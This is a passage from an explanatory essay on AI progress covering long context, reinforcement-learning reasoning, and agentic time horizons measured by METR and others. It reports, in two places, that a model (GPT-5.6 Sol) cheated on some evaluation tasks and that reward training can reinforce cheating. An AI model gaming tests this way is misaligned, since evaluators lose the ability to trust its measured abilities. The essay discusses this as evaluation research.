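In other cases the tools make performance worse. *AgentLongBench* (2026) gave models long records of interactions in which every clue was needed to solve a puzzle. At most lengths, models with added memory systems did worse than the same models reading the whole record, because the systems failed to retrieve some of the clues. A summary works if the agent can predict what it will need. A searchable record keeps everything, but the agent still has to realise there is something to look for.

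### Whether there was a breakthrough

Long context fits the stepwise account's description of an ability that depends on many separate methods. FlashAttention would not have helped a model that failed beyond its 2,048th position, and a better position encoding would not have made room for terabytes of keys and values.

The best-documented methods for handling long context took little compute to find. FlashAttention combined two established programming techniques, and its arithmetic can be checked on paper. Position interpolation required a short round of training on an existing model, and a hobbyist also thought of it. Large amounts of compute mattered more for using the methods, both in the extra training stage and in running models on long inputs. The compute needed for long inputs also gave people a reason to look for these methods, because attention's arithmetic was a small share of the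 computation at GPT-3's context length but would have been most of it at a million tokens.

The recent gains in usable length are harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't published how it raised GPT-6 Astra's retrieval score. Progress has also been uneven. CodingFleet lists scores near a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 32.2% for its successor, and attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off. If that is right, usable length depends partly on what developers choose to train for.

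The timing doesn't fit Besiroglu's rate very well. Growth rates estimated by Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that compute grew only about four- to tenfold between Erdil's guess and GPT-6 Astra's release, so near-perfect retrieval from a million tokens took far less than another thousandfold increase. Erdil could reasonably reply that retrieval is the easiest part of the ability he meant.

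If human-like ability includes learning a job over months, present methods may not be enough. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that removing unneeded text from the context window only eases the problem, and that much longer reasoning may require fundamentally changing how language models work. Epoch AI's eight months of screenshots would need a window 10,000 times as long as today's, and ordinary attention would then make 100 million times as many comparisons between tokens. Developers would have to skip nearly all of those comparisons, store experience much more compactly, or find a way for models to keep learning after training.

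## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Language models usually do better on a hard problem if they write out the steps before they answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer solution gives it more computation, and it can use each written step to work out the next. In 2022, Google researchers got models to do this by putting a few step-by-step solutions in the prompt, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Another group soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough. But a prompted model typically wrote only a few sentences and rarely corrected its own mistakes, and its answers improved little when it wrote more.

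OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, could write thousands of tokens before answering, switching approaches when it found an error. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and explained how it had trained it. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave its pretrained model problems without worked solutions to imitate and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The solutions grew longer during training, and the model started checking and revising its work. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

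### The training loop

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a typical version of this method. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 training steps worked like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 512 problems. A solution can be up to 16,384 tokens long.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
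3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the 16 solutions to the same problem.
4. It changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the above-average solutions and less likely to write the others.

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right solution scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The reward applies to the whole solution, not to individual steps, so a clever check and a pointless digression get the same credit if they appear in the same correct solution. Checking one's work becomes more common only because, over many thousands of solutions, it appears more often in correct ones than in wrong ones.

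If all 16 solutions are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will get at least one success in 81% of groups of 16, compared with only 1.6% for a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts. An untrained model picks tokens at random from a list of perhaps 100,000, so its chance of writing even one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. AlphaZero could start from random moves because a chess position has only a few dozen legal moves and a fair number of random games end in a win. For language, pretraining has to raise the success rate enough for the rewards to be useful.

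The reinforcement learning loop takes relatively little compute. Cheng and colleagues' model generated about 1.6 million solutions. Even if every solution had reached the maximum length, generating them and training on them would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

A better pretrained model also learns faster from the same rewards. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Over the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved, R, followed

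R = R₀ + B · log₁₀(C/C₀)

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at some reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and B grew with the amount of pretraining data. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

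Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide compute between the two stages. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. With little compute, it was better to use most of it to improve the model before reinforcement learning began. These models are tiny, so the percentages probably don't carry over to large language models, but the trend fits what developers did. They used very little reinforcement learning at first and much more later.

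### Whether the training adds anything new

One argument for calling reasoning a small step is that bringing it out of an existing model took little compute and few examples. In early 2025, the s1 paper described fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning. The model learned to reason at length, and adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop could improve its answers further. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, so it must already have had most of the necessary knowledge and skill.

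Reinforcement learning might therefore only make a model use its best existing methods more often. Researchers test this by letting the model attempt each problem many times. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, and pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@1024 is nearly 100%. If training raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model solves the first problem much more reliably, but pass@1024 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

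Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. Training raised pass@1 but left pass@1024 below the original model's. They also sorted the solutions by basic strategy, such as searching every possibility or simplifying the problem algebraically. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

But the same experiments also contain evidence for the other side. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model could rarely do, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In 12.7% of its solutions, the trained model used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few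 to show that the original model could never have used that search. Still, training that makes a very rare strategy the usual one is valuable, even if it creates no new strategies.

Shen and colleagues could check this more closely because they had access to the probability of every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also strengthened some wrong ones.

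The s1 result is weaker evidence for the small-step view than it seems. The 1,000 solutions came from a Google model that already reasoned at length, and nobody had such examples to train on before reinforcement learning produced a model like that. People had by then spent two years prompting models to think step by step without getting anything similar. Telling an ordinary model to keep reasoning doesn't produce the same steady improvement. For the trained models, one long chain of reasoning, in which a model can learn from its failed attempts, raised scores far more than spending the same number of tokens on many separate answers and taking a vote.

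So models in 2022 were probably close to having the ability, but people needed a new training method to bring it out. If no known prompt produces some other missing ability, forecasters can't tell from that how far away it is.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's AIME score, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out from the spacing of the marks that each covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more compute while answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

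At 33 points per hundredfold increase, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take close to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI graph, which included o1's successor o3, supports this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%.

Ord thinks this is very inefficient because a model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token. Developers could tolerate such small gains per unit of compute because they had started with almost no compute for reinforcement learning. The table is based on the assumption that the first reasoning model used 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which is roughly what Ord and Patel suppose.

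| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above, and by Ord's reading each step adds about 16 points on the AIME. The first step adds almost nothing to the cost of training, but the third makes the whole training process cost more than five times as much. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains were nearly over, and that most further progress would have to come from letting models think for longer. This would also be expensive, because developers pay for the extra thinking every time somebody uses the model. In one comparison, most of the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model came from letting it write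 solutions about 30 times as long.

Outsiders don't know how much compute these models took. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* takes this to mean compute for reinforcement learning. Ord's example puts o3 in the 10% row. But Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, which would put o3 much closer to the 100% row. The same post estimates that companies already had enough chips for another thirtyfold increase.

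Ord's straight line also can't continue for ever, since no model can score more than 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the results follow an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C½/C)^B)

where R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C½ is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The middle of this curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis. A developer who sees only that part can't tell where the ceiling is, and Shen and colleagues used the simpler formula for exactly this reason.

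Within these limits, the gains are fairly predictable. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and used it to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-weight model would learn. Cheng and colleagues had mixed success in predicting later scores from earlier ones, depending on the training problems and the test. Skill in one subject doesn't always carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

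Ord's estimate describes one method on one school contest, and developers have since improved both the method and the pretrained models. His forecast of slower progress from training has not held up well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so their progress can't have come mainly from the enormous increases in compute that Ord thought necessary.

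### The same loss and a much higher score

A wider comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. It jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer compared scores like these with the pretraining losses OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and has no effect on this loss. The middle columns of the table give the essay's figures as Faisal reports them. The essay uses Anthropic's own version of the index. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped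 up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no difference in loss. At the pace of earlier years, a gain that large would have taken nearly three years, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model and still scored well below o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

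The comparison may give reasoning training too much credit. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, a newer model. GPT-4.1 scores 137 on Epoch AI's index, so in that case the gain from reasoning would be about 10 points instead of 19. However, some of GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o could have come from its own post-training. The loss figures are also narrow, because OpenAI measured them on a sample of its own code. The 14-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is still very large, and it is less open to the objection about the base model.

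The loss figures also help explain why reasoning models came when they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from nearly three years later, differed little in loss. If that is right, OpenAI had a good enough pretrained model about a year and a half before it released o1. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, so it is less certain than the table.

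OpenAI seems to have needed to find the right training method more than it needed a larger pretraining run. This is the best evidence so far in this history that one idea can add a broad ability to existing models. DeepSeek's quick success with fewer chips suggests that the method was easier to copy than to find. But GPT-4 was slow and expensive to run, and the method became practical partly because of work on making models cheaper to run. Besiroglu's point that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight therefore applies here. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many experiments failed before o1, so the role of experiment compute remains unclear.

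Researchers had used rewards to train programs for decades, so using them to train reasoning was not a new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects. Researchers did have to find out how to apply rewards to long pieces of text, and the result depended heavily on pretraining.

### One speed-up or two

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among other models.

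April 2024 is five months before o1's preview, which seems too early for reasoning models to be the cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, describes a similar mismatch in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. There, the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 and includes models that don't reason before answering. The way people fit the lines may explain part of the mismatch. If scores jump suddenly and then rise faster, two fitted lines that have to meet will meet before the jump. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of about three points in September would move the bend back to April or May.

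Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump in AI capabilities and faster improvement. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, in which models write machine-learning code and get only five attempts, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so reasoning may have sped up progress much less in work that is hard to check automatically.

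OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index look more like a jump than a lasting speedup. They rose 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, then about 10 in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the acceleration of 2024 happened at OpenAI, which then led the field for long enough that its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. Each company has doubled its pace once, so the industry isn't moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up later because it started using reinforcement learning on a large scale later.

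The timing does not fit this explanation well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and already scored more than 7 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the Claude model of four months earlier. The explanation can account for a speed-up in late 2025 only if Anthropic's early reinforcement learning was modest and the company expanded it greatly later that year.

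Others think AI itself caused the second speed-up by helping Anthropic's researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed the company judged that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Globaia, which also summarises the assessment, notes that METR's trend includes unreleased models, which makes it steeper than the one Anthropic had published.

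A larger model could also account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a model family larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. The trend after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as before, which leaves some acceleration to explain, but less than a doubling.

There are several reasons to doubt that help from AI was the main cause. Matheus Popst points out that the acceleration of 2024 came at least 18 months before coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. Popst thinks the companies may have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point, which would give only a temporary boost. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot.

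Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI tools were responsible for the speedup, OpenAI should have sped up too, since its models are nearly as good. The argument draws on data that OpenAI published in November. Its researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and each contributor was changing roughly eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This is what one would expect if chips limit how many experiments researchers can run, however quickly AI writes the code.

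However, OpenAI did speed up in pretraining, where its loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, according to calculations in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). A late start with reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's rising scores, but it can't explain this faster fall, because developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins.

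## Planning and long autonomous work

A reasoning model can solve a mathematics problem using only its own text, but to repair a large program it has to run the program, read the error message, change a file and run the program again, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many actions like these. It requires planning, which means choosing steps that lead to the goal, as well as noticing when a step has failed and changing course. A long task also requires coherence, which means that the model is still working on the original problem after several hundred steps. Besiroglu listed coherence and agency as separate unlocks, but most tests measure them together, because a model that lacks either one fails the task.

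A program can have agency in one setting and nowhere else. In the 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that an AI has to pursue a goal for a long time to win at the strategy game *StarCraft*. Erdil replied that *StarCraft* was a very narrow environment and that the general skill was very different.

### How to read a time horizon

METR measures agency by comparing models with people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a large set of tasks. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

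METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes back the results of its actions. Finally, METR fits a curve of the form

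ln(P / (1 − P)) = k · (ln h − ln t)

where P is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people a time t. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 73% of tasks that take people 30 minutes and 27% of those that take eight hours. The left-hand side is then about 1 for the shorter tasks and about −1 for the longer ones. It reaches zero halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes, so the 50% horizon is two hours. The value of k is 2/ln 16, or about 0.72. For an 80% chance of success, the left-hand side must be ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 120 × e^(−1.39/0.72), or about 17 minutes.

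A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. For a thousand-hour task, METR has in mind work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count, because a thousand people could share them out. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

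A model's time horizon depends on more than its ability to keep working. Todd cites an early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. If the model failed only through fatal mistakes made at a constant rate, its chance of success would halve with every 14 hours of work, and its 80% horizon would be 4.5 hours. So some fairly short tasks must be too hard for it for other reasons. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, which succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

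### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

The pace then increased. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) began using a larger set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's plot showed a doubling about every four months before METR next updated it.

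That update came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

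| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the growth was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered that forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September.

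If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold. In 2025, Patel extrapolated the slower trend and projected that models would handle tasks of a month or a year by 2030. At the faster pace, they would handle month-long tasks in spring 2027 and year-long tasks in 2028.

### Why the latest figures are uncertain

Until November, METR had hardly any tasks long enough to test the best models. Only five of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newest tasks are longer, but the times people need for them are partly estimates, because timing many experts for a week each would be slow and expensive.

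Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR could not give a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the people who gave up raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed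 by more than 10%. An error that affected long tasks more than short ones could still distort the trend, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In data from 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the systems. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed most of the 2 to 30 minute range in 2024, which may explain part of that year's apparent speed-up but can't explain the growth from 50 minutes to a working week.

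### How the token budget changes the score

The number of tokens an agent can use in a test affects its measured horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, varied this limit for each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% success, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, it would take about 13 months of new models to match the gain from the extra tokens.

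The number of tokens an agent needs to complete a task rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the agent appears to lack an ability when it has only run out of tokens. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Comparing models at a small fixed budget therefore underestimates both the newest models' abilities and the rate of progress.

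The success rate rose steadily with the budget, and there was no threshold at which agents suddenly became able to work for a long time. The gains depended on whether an agent could check its work. An agent that writes a program, for example, can run it, see that it fails and try something else. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark without that kind of feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

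### What became of the tests from April 2025

Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that computer-use systems couldn't yet book a flight properly but would probably be able to by the end of the year. No standard benchmark covers booking flights, so it is hard to check whether he was right.

They have very probably reached that level since. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which a model operates ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Tasks that take a model 40 minutes are presumably harder than booking a flight, but a system that fails more than a quarter of them still needs somebody to check its work.

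Erdil gave little weight to the flight test. He said that nobody's job consists only of booking flights and that the hard part is combining such simple tasks.

Besiroglu's test of finishing a newly released Steam game was more demanding because the model would have no guides or earlier versions to learn from. Three kinds of games approximate this test in different ways.

*Pokémon*, in which Claude got stuck in early 2025, is a long game but not a new one. By September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space listed playing *Pokémon* among the usual demonstrations at model launches. A model that plays the game well has learned to act on existing advice about it, but hasn't shown that it could play well without that advice.

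*Slay the Spire* depends less on memory. The player climbs a tower and builds a deck of cards to fight monsters, and the cards offered differ between attempts, so no fixed list of moves will win. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. But people have written a lot about its strategy too, and an attempt takes hours rather than weeks.

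GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but only with OpenAI's own software. MindStudio, a company that analysed the results on its blog, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It adds that the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. The games are also much smaller than most games on Steam.

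Models can play long games they have read about and small games they haven't. Nobody has yet shown that they can finish any long, new game with complicated graphics. Erdil's forecast that AI systems will be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027 implies that they couldn't yet do so in November 2026.

### Work that a program can't check

Most of these tests have a clear right answer or a win screen, but many jobs don't, so the results may be a poor guide to how well AI would do those jobs. METR's own follow-up work supports this objection. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

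Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and people graded the results as they would a colleague's. In the first round, in October 2026, six models tried 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

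Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although their ECI scores are almost the same. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

The models' failures were partly failures of agency. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent repairing a program learns from a failed test that it has to try again, but it has to notice for itself that a research plan is dull, and these models often didn't.

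METR's November update found similar weaknesses. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier, METR (2026) had found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

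The size of this gap is less certain than it looks. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' ECI scores, because METR hadn't measured all the models. An employee who knows a project well also works faster than METR's newcomers, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Some real requests may also be impossible, and if nobody could fulfil 15% of them, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But these problems probably don't account for the gap, which is more than thirtyfold.

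Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, accepts that models are worse at work that is hard to check, but argues that they are improving at it quickly and are only a couple of years behind. In Todd's view, how easy a task is to check is a matter of degree. Todd also argues that the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that some of what models learn in mathematics and programming carries over. Todd allows that research judgement, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

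The two agree more about the present than their titles suggest. If horizons grow tenfold a year, being a year and a half behind means a gap of about 32 times, close to what Naam found at OpenAI. They disagree about whether the gap will stay the same or widen, and neither Naam's evidence nor Epoch AI's results are enough to settle it. Naam's evidence covers four months at one company. Epoch AI's results suggest quick progress from one Claude model to the next, with a rise from 65% to 82% in about a month, but none from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

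### Where the gains came from

Reinforcement learning for agents works much like the training loop for reasoning. The model's attempt includes commands, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the reward depends on the final result. Training therefore makes the model more likely to notice a failed test and fix the fault, just as it strengthens checking in mathematics. It can also strengthen cheating if cheating earns the reward.

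This training takes a lot of compute when the tasks are long. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and needs 50 million tokens for each attempt at a task. At two operations per weight per token, 16 attempts at one task take 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ten thousand such tasks would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times GPT-3's training compute, and would yield only one reward per attempt. Training a model to solve school mathematics problems takes hundreds of times less compute. This supports Besiroglu's point that an ability can require a lot of compute even if the method behind it is simple and already known.

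Companies expanded reinforcement learning without producing a sudden jump in agency. Greenblatt had thought it might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps that year. Models passed eight hours about six months after GPT-5.

Larger models probably helped as well. Todd infers that Claude Mythos was about five times as large as Anthropic's earlier models because it cost about five times as much to use. Todd estimated that its lead over them in agentic work was worth six months of ordinary progress, although it arrived only two months after Opus 4.6. However, dprkay quotes METR as being confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Both can be right, because one unusually large model can bring a jump even if the company's training compute grows at its usual rate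 over the year.

Scaffolds improved too, and OpenAI's software for ARC-AGI-3 shows how much they can matter. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space describes the model as "lightly looped", which probably means it passes information through some of its layers more than once. If so, a change in network design also contributed. OpenAI hasn't published how much each of these added.

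One training method produced reasoning, but no single new idea seems to have produced agency, which probably came mainly from applying that same method to tasks with tools. Besiroglu counts reasoning and agency as two unlocks, each needing about a thousand times more compute. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon grew about 17-fold, while training compute probably grew only three- to sixfold. Agency in well-specified computer work therefore took a much smaller increase in compute than Besiroglu's count implies, and it arrived earlier than Erdil expected.

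### One ability or several

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster and faster, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader of Todd's blog objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can build a feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a million-line project for years.

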